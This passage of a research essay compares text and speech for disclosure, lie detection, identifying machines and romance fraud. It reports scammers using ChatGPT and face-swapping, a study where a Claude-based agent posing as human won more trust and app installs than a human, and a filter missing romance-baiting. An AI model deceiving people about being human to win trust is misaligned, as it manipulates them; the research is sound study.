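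In surveys, people might report revealing more face to face because of who they are talking to rather than the channel. Surveys often ask about existing relationships, and most people see their closest friends and partners in person. The pooled result also includes video, so it doesn't measure the effect of text alone.

The same experiment can show more disclosure in speech or in text, depending on how researchers measure it. Suppose two people talk for 20 minutes and make 200 remarks, 40 of them personal (20%). Two others type for 20 minutes and make 60 remarks, 24 of them personal (40%). In each conversation, six remarks reveal something the speaker would hide from most people.

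- By amount, the talkers disclose more: 40 personal remarks against 24.
- By share, the typists do: 40% of their remarks are personal, against 20%.
- By average depth, the typists do again: a quarter of their personal remarks are secrets, against 15%.
- By number of secrets, there is no difference.

If the typists had an hour, they would overtake the talkers on every measure of disclosure. Jiang and colleagues adjusted for how much people said, so their finding is about the share of it that was self-disclosure. It is also hard to decide what counts as disclosure. In Joinson and Paine's example, a person who claims to be the world's worst cook could be revealing something, asking for help or joking. Nabity-Grover, Thatcher and Johnston (2022), in *Contextualizing Self-Disclosure to the Online Environment*, reviewed research on online disclosure and found that both the measures and the results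 were inconsistent.

For attachment, how intimate a disclosure is probably matters more than how much someone discloses. In the meta-analysis by Collins and Miller, effects on attraction were larger in studies that varied the intimacy of disclosures than in studies that varied the amount. A swindler may care more about amount, because dull facts such as an employer's name or the date of a pension payment can be useful. Text could therefore be better at creating closeness even if people reveal more information per hour when they speak.

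### When the listener is a machine

People often tell computers things they keep from other people. Joinson and Paine describe a study in which patients at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases reported more sexual partners and more symptoms to a computer than to a doctor. Because the computer removed both the doctor's face and the doctor's judgement, the study can't separate their effects. Automated telephone interviews come closer to doing so, because respondents hear a voice but know no live interviewer is on the line. These respondents report more sensitive information than people in other telephone interviews.

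In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested whether people disclose more when they feel less judged, using a virtual human, an animated character that conducts an interview. They recruited 239 adults for a simulated medical intake appointment, according to Hatmaker's *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*. They told half that a computer controlled the character and half that a person did. Pacific Standard's *I'd Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that those who believed they were talking only to a computer disclosed more openly and were less afraid of doing so. The researchers attributed this to the sense that "no one is observing or judging".

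Both groups talked to a character with a face, so the absence of a face can't explain the difference. *It's Only a Computer*, a companion study by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, also rules out the way the machine behaved. The researchers varied whether a hidden human or software controlled the character, and separately varied which one participants believed was in control. Participants who believed it was software felt less resistance to disclosing and tried less hard to make a good impression, even when a human was actually in control. Who really controlled the character affected only how usable participants found the system.

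These studies had no text condition, so they can't show whether removing the face would have made people even more candid. A 1996 experiment by Sproull and colleagues suggests it might. People presented themselves more favourably to a talking face on a screen than to a text-only interface, so they seemed to care somewhat about appearances even when the face belonged to a machine.

People also don't always open up when there is no human interviewer. In a 1999 study that Joinson and Paine cite, almost 95% of internet users had at some point refused to give a website personal information, and over 40% had given false details about themselves. They worried about what companies would do with the information, which is a different fear from embarrassment.

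In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to discuss migration policy with an AI interviewer by voice, by typed chat or in whichever of the two they preferred. The final sample contained 571 people. Those who spoke used about 609 words on average and those who typed used about 300, even though the typed interviews lasted longer. Typed answers had longer sentences and more complex language. They also grew shorter after about the tenth exchange, which Wuttke and colleagues attributed to fatigue.

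This does not show that speakers revealed twice as much. Spoken answers contain more repetition and filler, and opinions about migration are not secrets. The word counts also combine people assigned to a channel with people who chose one, and most of those with a choice chose chat. Dropout was concentrated among people assigned to voice, so the remaining speakers may have been unusually comfortable talking to a machine. The two interviewers also ran on different AI models, and Wuttke and colleagues warn against attributing the difference entirely to the channel. Still, a company that wants users to say a lot about themselves would have little reason to prefer typing.

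The effect of text itself is fairly narrow. Strangers who type to each other have fewer ways to learn about one another, so they ask more questions and devote a larger share of what they write to personal matters. A reader may also take a typed confession as a stronger sign of closeness. Whether people will admit something embarrassing seems to depend more on whether they believe another person is judging them, and Lucas's participants were still willing to do so when the machine had a face. Comparing the two effects would require an experiment that varies both the channel and who people think is listening. Until someone runs one, the best guess is that a man who tells a text chatbot about his drinking would also tell a voice chatbot, as long as he believes nobody else can hear.

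## Judging honesty and identity without a voice or face

Suppose Colin tells Hannah that he is a widower and that a back injury will keep him from meeting her this month. She has to judge whether this is true, how he feels about her, and whether he is the man he seems to be. They only write to each other, so she can't hear him hesitate or see him look away.

According to *Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, people believe that e-mail and instant messages make deception easier because they carry fewer nonverbal cues. People also consider themselves more honest than their peers in every channel, and they perceive the widest gap in text.

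Hearing a voice or seeing a face does little to help people spot lies. There is more evidence that it helps them tell what someone feels or who they are, although software that copies voices and faces is now making identity harder to check in speech too.

### Spotting lies by transcript, voice and video

People are bad at detecting lies even when they can see and hear the speaker. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they were told.

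| What judges had | Correct judgments | Statements judged truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Silent video | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Voice only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Voice and video | 54.0% | 56.3% |

These averages come from different studies, whose speakers and lies may have differed. Bond and DePaulo therefore also looked at 50 studies that varied the channel experimentally. Judges again did worst with silent video. They did better with written transcripts, and not significantly worse than with sound, though Bond and DePaulo give no percentage for transcripts. Only ten comparisons were between transcripts and silent video, so a small disadvantage for text could have gone unnoticed. It could hardly be large, since judges with both voice and picture beat guessing by only four percentage points.

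Cues help so little partly because liars give off few reliable ones. A meta-analysis of 158 possible signs of lying found that most were unrelated to lying and the rest only weakly related. People also look for the wrong signs. Levine (2018) notes that people all over the world believe liars avoid eye contact. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a meta-analysis of the cues people rely on, found that people were more likely to judge someone to be lying when that person seemed incompetent (a correlation of 0.59).

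Bond and DePaulo think that people picture a liar as anxious and guilt-ridden, and that this stereotype is mainly visual. In line with this, viewers of silent video judged 47% of speakers truthful when the speakers had a strong motive to be believed, compared with 54% when they had no such motive. Motivation made no difference to how honest people sounded. On a video call, someone might therefore mistake a shy person for a liar, and a practised swindler who held their gaze would seem honest. Text removes some evidence about honesty, but much of that evidence is misleading.

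Text doesn't seem to make people more trusting. In the few experiments that compared transcripts with recordings that had sound and picture, people judged the transcripts less truthful.

In these experiments, unlike in ordinary life, judges usually know that some of the statements are lies, and typically half of them are. Suppose instead that Hannah hears 100 statements, of which 10 are lies. At the average rates, she would catch about 5 of the lies and wrongly doubt 35 of the 90 truths, so only about one in eight of her accusations would be correct. Accusing people that often would damage her friendships. Truth-default theory holds that people therefore believe each other unless something makes them suspicious. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data from this standpoint, including what the usual even split between lies and truths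 implies.

Whether suspicion ever arises may be the more relevant question in a long correspondence. Bond and DePaulo excluded people who already knew each other, but some judges had seen the speaker before. In experiments that varied this, earlier exposure raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.9%. Across the wider set of studies, judges were also slightly more willing to believe a speaker they had seen before. Weeks of messages might similarly make Hannah a little better at noticing Colin's lies but a little less inclined to look for them.

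### Liars who try hard

Transcripts of spoken lies are a poor substitute for typed lies, because the speaker had to make up the words on the spot, while a writer can plan and edit. Bond and DePaulo found that people are slightly worse at detecting prepared lies than unprepared ones, which suggests that having time to write should help a liar.

*The Motivational Enhancement Effect* (Woodworth, Hancock and Goorha, 2005) tested lie detection in 74 pairs of students who didn't know each other. Each pair discussed topics such as a recent mistake and their most unpleasant job, either in person or by typed chat. After about five minutes to plan, one student in each pair, the sender, lied on two topics and told the truth on two others. To motivate half of the senders, the researchers told them that skill at lying predicts success in careers and friendships. Afterwards both partners reviewed a video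 or transcript and rated the sender's truthfulness on each topic from 0 to 10.

The researchers measured accuracy as the gap between the two partners' ratings, so a smaller gap means a better judgment. The average gap was 3.62 in text and 3.93 in person, not a significant difference. In text, partners judged motivated senders significantly less accurately than unmotivated ones, but in person motivation had no significant effect.

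Woodworth and colleagues conclude that motivated liars do best in text, where they have time to edit and no nervous behaviour to hide. This is plausible and fits an earlier experiment they cite, in which motivated liars fooled more people who read a transcript than unmotivated liars did, but fewer people who could also see and hear them.

But the averages support a less alarming reading. People who typed were, if anything, slightly more accurate overall, so text must have made unmotivated senders easier to catch by more than it protected motivated ones. The study is also small, with about 18 pairs in each condition, and a student who wants to seem socially skilled has much less at stake than a professional fraudster.

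Still, the result for motivated senders is worrying, because chat partners rated them about equally truthful whether or not they lied, while partners who met them in person rated them less truthful when they lied. Romance scammers resemble these senders far more than the unmotivated ones, because they have a strong motive and plenty of time.

Written lies leave some traces. Hancock, Curry and colleagues (2008) analysed 242 chat transcripts and found that liars used more words and referred to themselves less often. Woodworth and colleagues report from related work that motivated liars avoided causal phrases, while unmotivated ones used more simple denials. Few readers would notice such patterns, and an honest person can also write at length. The reader can also check text later, which is a more practical advantage. If Colin gives two different years for his wife's death, Hannah can scroll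 back and compare them, which she could not do after a phone call.

### Reading tone and feeling

Text has a clearer disadvantage when people try to work out what someone feels. In experiments from 2005, Justin Kruger, Nicholas Epley and colleagues had people convey sarcastic and serious remarks by e-mail or in a voice recording. Senders expected their tone to come across equally well in both, but listeners recognised it much more often than readers, who did little better than chance. The researchers attributed the senders' overconfidence to egocentrism, meaning that writers hear the sarcasm they intend and forget that readers can't.

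The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* describes three studies by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger, in which people were poor at judging the emotional tone of e-mails from friends as well as from strangers. Some readers mistook a friendly joke for an insult, and others mistook a cutting remark for praise.

These errors leave room for the idealisation that the hyperpersonal model describes, because a reader who already likes a writer can interpret an ambiguous sentence favourably. But they can also start quarrels. If Hannah mistakes Colin's dry joke about her father's hives for contempt, their friendship may end. Poor emotional accuracy therefore does not by itself make text more seductive.

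A face seems to add much less than a voice does, and adding one to a voice did not seem to help people judge emotions much in the experiments below. Kraus (2017), in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, reported that people judged others' emotions more accurately when they only heard them than when they also saw them, but this advantage is doubtful. Kraus also analysed three of the five experiments with a different measure of accuracy and found no significant difference between voice alone and voice with a picture. *Voice-only does not meaningfully improve detection of emotions* (2018), a comment that reanalysed all five, concluded that the advantage was too slight to matter in practice.

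A listener who is good at recognising sincere feelings may still be fooled by false affection over the phone, since the person faking it will try to produce the same tone of voice. The poor results for detecting lies by voice suggest that many of these attempts would succeed.

### How thoughtful someone seems

Hearing a voice also affects how people judge the speaker's mental capacities. Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, recorded six people giving their views on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, and country or rap music. About 300 others watched, heard or read one of these statements and rated the speaker on traits such as rationality and sophistication. The scale ran from −3 to 3, with 0 for an average person. People who disagreed with a speaker gave an average rating of 0.63 if they heard the statement but only 0.06 if they read it. Adding video made no significant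 difference, and the channel had no significant effect on ratings from people who agreed with the speaker.

Transcribed speech may read badly, so the second experiment had supporters of various candidates in the 2016 American presidential primaries both speak and type their reasons. Their typed statements did not do significantly better than transcripts of their speech. Among people who disagreed with them, the voice conditions averaged 0.71 and the text conditions 0.19.

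People who heard an opponent also reported being somewhat more persuaded than people who read one (2.49 versus 2.10 on a scale from 0 to 6). The persuasion score combined questions about whether people's beliefs had changed with questions about how rational and carefully considered the speaker's views seemed. It therefore partly measures the same impression again and is fairly weak evidence that voice changes minds.

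In *The Sound of Intellect*, Schroeder and Epley (2015) found that evaluators, including professional recruiters, also rated job candidates as more competent and thoughtful after hearing their pitches than after reading them. These results seem to conflict with the chat interviews by Walther, DeAndrea and Tong, where men came across as at least as intelligent in text as by voice. However, those interviewers could ask questions and get replies, while Schroeder and Epley's evaluators received only a finished statement. An exchange may give a writer other ways to seem intelligent.

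Text can therefore be a handicap for a manipulator whose target is sceptical, because readers find it easier than listeners do to dismiss an opponent as stupid. But a voice has to sound authentic to have this benefit. In their fourth experiment, Schroeder and colleagues compared an authentic voice with a "mindless" one. Among people who disagreed with the speaker, the mindless voice made the speaker seem colder than a transcript did. On traits related to warmth and emotion, the speaker was rated 0.37 on average with the authentic voice, −0.04 with the mindless voice and 0.41 with the transcript.

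A human voice can also lead people to mistake a computer's writing for a person's. Schroeder and colleagues describe experiments from 2016 in which people were more likely to think a human had composed a speech if they heard an actor read it than if they read it themselves. This happened whether or not a computer had written the speech.

### Telling a person from a machine

The Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, is the standard way to study whether people can recognise a machine. A judge exchanges written messages with a human and a computer, then decides which is the human. Turing wanted typewritten answers so that tone of voice would not help the judge and the test would separate intellectual abilities from physical ones.

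In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 284 students and online workers. Judges chatted with a human and an AI system side by side for five minutes. The researchers told some of the AI models to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used this persona, judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human.

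| AI system | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

ELIZA was included to check that judges were not simply guessing. They weren't, but they still picked it as the human 23% of the time, which suggests that some of them were not very good at the task. Neither age, knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently improved accuracy across both groups. Most judges made small talk or asked about feelings and experiences. They did better when they said something strange or tried a trick, such as telling their partner to ignore its previous instructions. A partner who didn't know something that any AI should know was also more likely to be human.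 Few people would test a new friend in these ways, so someone who isn't expecting a machine would probably do worse than these judges.

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports a smaller test in which people told humans from AI with 72% accuracy. This is compatible with Jones and Bergen's result, because the AI messages were on average more than three times as long as the human ones, and short AI messages looked much more human. Judges in Jones and Bergen's test were also right 64% of the time against GPT-4.5 without its persona. People can often recognise a chatbot that writes in its usual style, but they have little chance if the operator has told it to write like a person, as a fraudster would.

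Machines have had more trouble passing as human by voice than by text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) collected 2,968 judgments of conversations between 28 people and nine AI systems that listen and reply in speech, and none of the systems passed. A phone call therefore still gave people some protection against a fully automated partner, at least with the systems available by early 2026. But the text and voice tests also differed in other ways, including the models used and what judges had to do, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of voice. The protection also depends on flaws that developers are trying to remove, and the researchers offer their ratings of 18 aspects of human-likeness as a guide for that work.

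### Recognising a particular person

Passing as a specific person is harder than passing as some human, because that person's friends know how they write. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that imitated one of the researchers, using ten years of that person's messages. Twenty friends and colleagues then judged text chats. They picked the AI over another friend imitating the researcher in 7 of 10 rounds, and the real researcher over the AI in 13 of 20.

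Neither result differs significantly from guessing, and with so few rounds, only a very large difference would have been significant. The study suggests that the AI was at least competitive with human impostors, but it doesn't show that friends can't recognise each other in text. The rules also made recognition harder. Players had to discuss an invented problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask personal questions, such as what they had given each other for a birthday. Other research that Wellyanto and colleagues cite found that AI imitations based on a person's private messages mostly failed to convince acquaintances but did much better with strangers. Most targets of a romance scam are strangers to the person whose photographs they see.

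Until recently, the obvious way to check for an impostor was to ask for a call. His voice could give him away, and video showed whether his face matched the photographs. Voice and video helped people detect deception through these identity checks, not by revealing nervous habits.

That protection is now much weaker. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners thought that recordings of a real voice and its AI copy came from the same person about 80% of the time, and they recognised AI voices as artificial only about 60% of the time. Alexander Diel and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 56 papers found that people's accuracy was about 57% for fake video and 62% for fake audio, neither reliably better than guessing. Both studies mostly concern recordings, and a live call gives the listener more chances to notice something wrong. But generation software has improved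 since these studies, and romance scammers already use live face-swapping on video calls.

The failure of AI systems in the spoken Turing test offers little reassurance about scams that use cloned voices. Those systems had to decide what to say and when to say it, whereas a swindler speaking through a cloned voice supplies the timing, laughter and interruptions himself, and the software only has to change how he sounds.

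A call can therefore still expose a careless impostor, but a familiar voice or a matching face no longer proves who is speaking. Shared history is a better test if the impostor hasn't read the old messages. Someone who gets a strange request from a brother can ask what the two of them broke in their grandmother's kitchen. Hannah can't test Colin this way, because everything she knows about him came from him.

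## How romance scams use text

Colin tells Hannah a story that is common in romance fraud, about a widower whom bad luck keeps from meeting her. In these scams, a criminal with an invented identity courts someone, usually found on a dating site or social media, and then asks for money. The courtship can last for months and takes place largely in writing, so romance scams are the most obvious real-life evidence that text helps manipulators. They show in detail how someone can fall in love with a person who doesn't exist, but it is much harder to tell whether text made the difference.

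### Whitty's seven stages

Monica Whitty carried out the best-known research on victims. *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013) reports interviews with 14 women and six men, most of them three to five hours long. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000, and the other four had believed in the relationship without paying. The false relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years.

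Whitty divides the scam into seven stages. In the first, before the criminal appears, a person badly wants to find an ideal partner. In the second, that person sees a profile that seems to offer one. The profile has an attractive stolen photograph and often contains little else. Women typically saw profiles of a well-off officer or businessman, often widowed with a child, while heterosexual men saw profiles of a young woman who was a student or had a badly paid job. Victims imagined the missing details, as the hyperpersonal model's account of idealisation predicts.

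The third stage is grooming, which largely determines whether the victim will pay. *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (Whitty, 2015) also draws on posts from a support website and an interview with an officer of Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency. Scammers usually declared their love within a week or two and asked to move from the dating site to e-mail and instant messaging. Most people who meet on a dating site try to see each other within weeks, but a scammer who claims to be stationed in Iraq has an excuse not to meet and can spend months writing instead.

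The fourth stage, the sting, starts with a request for money. Some scammers ask for a present or a small sum and raise the amount once the victim complies. Others invent an emergency that leaves no time to think. One woman sent more than £90,000 over a weekend after about a month of contact. If the victim refuses, the scammer goes back to grooming and tries again later.

In the fifth stage, the requests continue until the victim runs out of money, leaves or learns the truth. Whitty compares the scam to a slot machine that shows three lemons and an orange, a near win that keeps people paying. For example, a victim buys a plane ticket so the couple can finally meet, then hears of an accident on the way to the airport. One woman dressed up and spent £50 getting to the airport to meet a man who never arrived.

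In the sixth stage, which occurred in only a few cases, the scammer persuaded the victim to perform sexual acts in front of a webcam once the victim's money was gone, and sometimes used the recording for blackmail. The seventh stage was a second fraud. Most victims who learned the truth from the police were drawn back in, either by someone new or by the same criminal. Some scammers posed as police officers who could recover the money for a fee. Others admitted the fraud but claimed they had since fallen in love with the victim.

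### What the relationship was like for victims

Several victims told Whitty that they had felt addicted. Judy (not her real name) became attached to a man the scammer had invented. The scammer e-mailed her every morning and chatted with her by instant messenger for about two hours every night. She said she came to "live for that email to come through in the morning". She worried when there was a gap and felt relief when a message arrived.

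Victims told the scammers more about their lives than they had told anyone else, and often found this therapeutic. Many realised only afterwards that the scammer had revealed much less. A summary of Whitty's research that the SCARS Institute has republished describes a "double hit" in which victims lost a relationship as well as their money. They grieved for the relationship and, even after they believed they had been scammed, struggled to accept that it had never been real.

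Whitty thinks text contributed to these bonds partly because it leaves a record. Victims reread the romantic e-mails many times, which they could not have done with a phone call. They seem to have reread them mostly for pleasure, not to look for contradictions.

Many victims asked for evidence and received forged boarding passes and official letters. One woman wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, and the scammer added a Nigerian ambassador to the story to explain it. Most victims dismissed a warning from at least one friend or relative. Whitty explains this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by explaining one of them away. If that is right, a lack of cues was only part of the problem, because victims also found reasons to discount good evidence of fraud.

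Meeting people in person did not always end the deception either. Some of the women travelled to Ghana to sign papers for a supposed fortune, and armed men held them there for days. They returned to Britain still believing in the relationship and kept paying until the police intervened.

Whitty concludes that the scammer creates a hyperpersonal relationship, and the circumstances match the conditions of the hyperpersonal model. But Whitty did not compare these victims with people whom scammers had courted mainly by telephone, so the interviews can't show that writing made the bonds stronger. The interviews also rely on the memories of people who already knew they had been scammed.

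These relationships involved phone calls as well as text. Some scammers called every morning and night. One man told Whitty that the voice he heard had seemed to match the photograph of a young woman, although the scammer was male. Victims also spoke to supporting characters in the scam. One woman said she still missed her friendship with a "diplomat" because she had talked to him so much.

### Romance-baiting as an industry

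Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues reviewed research from 2000 to 2021 in *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* and found that Whitty's model was the dominant framework. Most of the studies focused on victims, and only eight on offenders. Victims can describe what a scammer wrote, but they can't say how many people wrote it or why the scammers worked by text.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most because traffickers forced them to. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The compounds practise romance-baiting, a fraud that builds an emotional bond over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Romance-baiting victims expect to get richer, whereas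 the victims Whitty studied mostly thought they were helping a partner in trouble.

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into contact, trust-building and extraction, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker. In the contact stage, workers send many opening messages, some of which look like texts to a wrong number. When people reply, the workers ask about their jobs, family and investing experience, and drop those who seem poor, sceptical or slow to answer.

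Scammers build trust through weeks or months of daily messages. They invent a partner who shares the victim's interests, has a plausible past and is good with money. They bring up investing gradually, presented as advice from someone who cares. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı et al., 2026) also describes scammers exploiting people's wish to improve themselves.

In the extraction stage, the victim puts money into a fake trading platform that displays invented profits. The scammers often allow a small withdrawal, which makes the platform look genuine, and then press for larger deposits. A victim who tries to withdraw a large sum runs into fees, frozen accounts or technical errors.

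Gressel and colleagues mapped the staff of one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. They found that 87% worked on contact and trust-building, while the remaining 13% handled extraction, management, money laundering and technology. The often-quoted figure that 87% of scam labour consists of conversation comes from this one division and may not hold for the industry. It also measures how much work the conversations take, not how much they contribute to a victim's decision to pay.

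The workers who build the relationship do not usually collect the money. Of the 145 insiders, 127 described systematic handovers. Senior specialists take over once the victim trusts the supposed partner, because getting the money requires someone who can improvise and respond to resistance, and a mistake could waste weeks of work. Several people may also share the writing before the handover. In text, the victim can feel close to what seems to be one person, because the name and photograph stay the same whoever is typing. On the phone, they would probably notice the change of voice.

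When victims want to see their partner, scam compounds arrange a short video call in which a worker uses face-swapping software or a stand-in appears on camera. From mid-2024, at least three quarters of the insiders who discussed AI described brief face-swapped calls as part of the work. These calls defeat the identity check that video used to provide, and the relationship then returns to text.

All 34 insiders in these later interviews also reported daily use of ChatGPT. Workers used it to polish their messages, translate them and draft replies from the chat history. Gressel and colleagues found no case in which AI ran the whole trust-building stage by itself. The main obstacle was that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model's output.

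### A week with a human and an AI partner

To test whether an AI system could do the trust-building, Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment on WhatsApp. The researchers told participants they would chat with two people for a study of how relationships form online. One partner was a university staff member, but the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with help from GPT-4o.

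Both partners presented themselves as the opposite sex to the participant but kept the conversation platonic. They followed similar week-long plans based on real scams, without a fixed script. Participants could exchange only written messages, and the researchers asked them to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. The human partners had six hours of training. The AI agent had a detailed persona and delayed its replies to seem human.

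Thirty-two people enrolled and ten withdrew, leaving 22 for the analysis. At the end of the week, before learning the truth, they rated both partners on several scales of trust and connection. They trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007). A difference this large would be very unlikely if people trusted both partners equally. The AI's advantage was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and felt connection (p = 0.020). It was not statistically significant for how reliable the partner seemed (p = 0.076) or for a separate scale of trust in online conversation (p = 0.085).

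On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human 18% (about four). Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant but give no p-value. With so few people, an exact test for paired answers would reach significance only if all four who complied with the human's request had also complied with the AI's.

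The requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it had claimed during the week to be helping a friend improve. Some participants may have found the productivity app more useful, or agreed as a favour. Participants also knew that both partners were part of a university study, which made installing an app feel much safer than if a stranger had asked. Sending someone one's savings is a much larger step than installing an app.

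The trust result is stronger, but the AI's attentiveness may explain much of it. Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the AI, which answered within minutes, restarted conversations that had gone quiet and never had other work to do. One participant called it a very good listener, and another said that its company was "almost addictive". The human partners were chatting as part of their jobs, without the months of practice or the fear of punishment that workers in a scam compound have, so a real scammer might have done better against the AI.

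Some participants had suspected the AI, but most accepted its excuses. One asked whether their partner was using AI to reply, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Participants may instead have noticed the signs earlier but had no reason to act on them, which would fit truth-default theory.

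The experiment is good evidence that an AI system can win a stranger's trust over a week of messages. It did not test whether text is better than speech for winning trust, because everybody typed. Talking on the phone for ten minutes a day with the same attentive partner might have produced more or less trust.

### Reported losses in 2025

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), Americans filed 23,159 complaints about confidence and romance fraud in 2025 and reported losing $929 million, an average of about $40,000 per complaint. People aged 60 or over reported $584 million of these losses. Romance-baiting losses may be recorded as investment fraud instead, because the victim thinks of the payment as an investment. The FBI recorded $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud, from 61,559 complaints. This total combines cases that began with a romance and cases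 that began with an advertisement or an investment group.

Losses to romance scams reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, rose by 22% in 2025, to $1.48 billion (FTC, 2026). The FTC's announcement prints "million", which must be a slip, since Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives the agency's total for the first nine months alone as more than $1.16 billion. The FTC also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, presumably a median, because the nine-month figures average about $21,000 per report. Most victims lose a few thousand dollars or less, while a minority lose enough to raise the average tenfold.

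The FBI and FTC totals can't be added together, since one person may report to both. Both also miss most cases. An FTC (2026) analysis of fraud on social media cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau. Shame probably makes victims of romance fraud even less likely to report it. In Britain, the national reporting centre identified 592 victims in 2011, while a representative survey by Whitty and Tom Buchanan suggested that almost 230,000 people might have been conned at some point.

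These figures show that the harm is large, but they don't measure how much text contributes to it. The FBI's romance category includes some frauds that depend on speech, such as calls in which a cloned voice imitates a grandchild in distress. Victims reported losing over $5 million to AI-assisted distress scams like these. The FBI linked $19 million, about 2% of all confidence and romance losses, to AI, though many victims would not know if AI had helped write the messages they received.

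### Why scammers write

Gressel and colleagues describe romance-baiting as inherently text-based, but most of the advantages of text in their interviews concern cost and organisation. A worker can keep dozens of typed conversations going at once, while a phone call takes their full attention. Managers can train inexperienced people by giving them lines to paste. Workers can use software to translate messages into Arabic or Portuguese before sending them. Someone working under threat of violence can type a cheerful "good morning" without sounding frightened.

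Writing also hides the scammer's age, sex and accent, although a disguised voice seems to have fooled the man in Whitty's study too. As in the example of the ten swindlers, these advantages would help scammers even if text were worse than speech at creating a bond. Insiders from the syndicates described cost as the main barrier to automation with AI, and did not say that machines were worse at winning trust. Scammers who reject a promising tool because forced labour is cheaper might well accept a weaker channel to save money too.

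The strength of victims' feelings is a poor guide to how well text creates attachment, because scammers select their victims. Suppose a scam compound messages 10,000 strangers, 300 answer, workers keep talking to the 40 who seem lonely and well-off, and five eventually pay. All five might describe the relationship as the most intense of their lives. A researcher who interviewed them would learn how the scam feels when it succeeds, but nothing about the 9,995 people on whom it failed. The interviews also wouldn't show whether calling 10,000 strangers would have produced fewer such victims or more.

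The amount of contact matters as well. Judy spent two hours a night with someone who gave her his full attention, and said that people can live together and talk less than that. Social information processing theory predicts that people can become as close through text as through speech if they have enough time, and a scam that lasts a year gives them plenty. Months of affectionate phone calls might have had the same effect on her.

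Scammers also telephone when it helps and stage video calls when the victim needs reassurance. Those calls could mean that text alone isn't persuasive enough, or only that the scammer has to remove a doubt. The calls are brief, but that doesn't show which explanation is right, since a scammer has good reason to keep a call short if the victim might notice that the face is fake.

The FTC's figures on fraud in general suggest that criminals use whatever channel reaches their targets. In 2025, fraud that began on social media caused the largest losses for every age group under 80, while fraud that began by telephone did so for people aged 80 and over. Nearly 60% of those who lost money to a romance scam said that it had begun on social media. The FTC attributes this to scammers' ability to reach billions of people there at very little cost and tailor their approach to what people have posted.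 These findings can be explained without assuming that text is especially good at manipulating people.

Some features of text probably help scammers in each conversation, such as the time it gives them to consult a colleague and the record it leaves for the victim to reread. Software can also search that record for signs of fraud, but so far this has not hindered romance-baiting much. Gressel and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, on artificial conversations. It flagged 97.6% of those about tax scams but only 2% of those from the contact and trust-building stages of romance-baiting, when a scammer's messages look like friendship. It flagged even those few for the wrong reasons.

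Before the internet, romance scammers worked by post. Men answered personal advertisements in adult magazines, received letters and revealing photographs from a supposed admirer, and then sent money. Letters may have suited the fraud because they stirred the imagination, or because postage was cheaper than international calls.

Cheap synthetic speech may help separate these explanations. Once software can hold thousands of convincing phone conversations at once, in any language and voice, text will lose most of its advantages in cost and concealment. If scammers then switch to calling, they probably used text for those advantages. If they keep writing, text may create stronger bonds than speech, although scammers might also stay with it because strangers are more willing to answer a message than a call.

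## Why AI persuades well in writing

Most of scammers' reasons for using text have to do with how many people one operator can reach. AI systems also have an advantage within a single written conversation, because they can produce a long, relevant reply almost instantly, while a human has to think and type.

AI's advantage in producing many words quickly doesn't depend on missing cues. A chatbot could deliver just as many words if its messages appeared beside a live video of an expressive face, which would give the reader plenty of cues. A handwritten letter has few cues, but it delivers words slowly. The hyperpersonal model explains how Colin's writing might charm Hannah, but he needs most of an evening to compose one good reply, and an AI system doesn't. Text could therefore make AI more persuasive than speech would, even if it makes people less persuasive.

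### Where the information hypothesis came from

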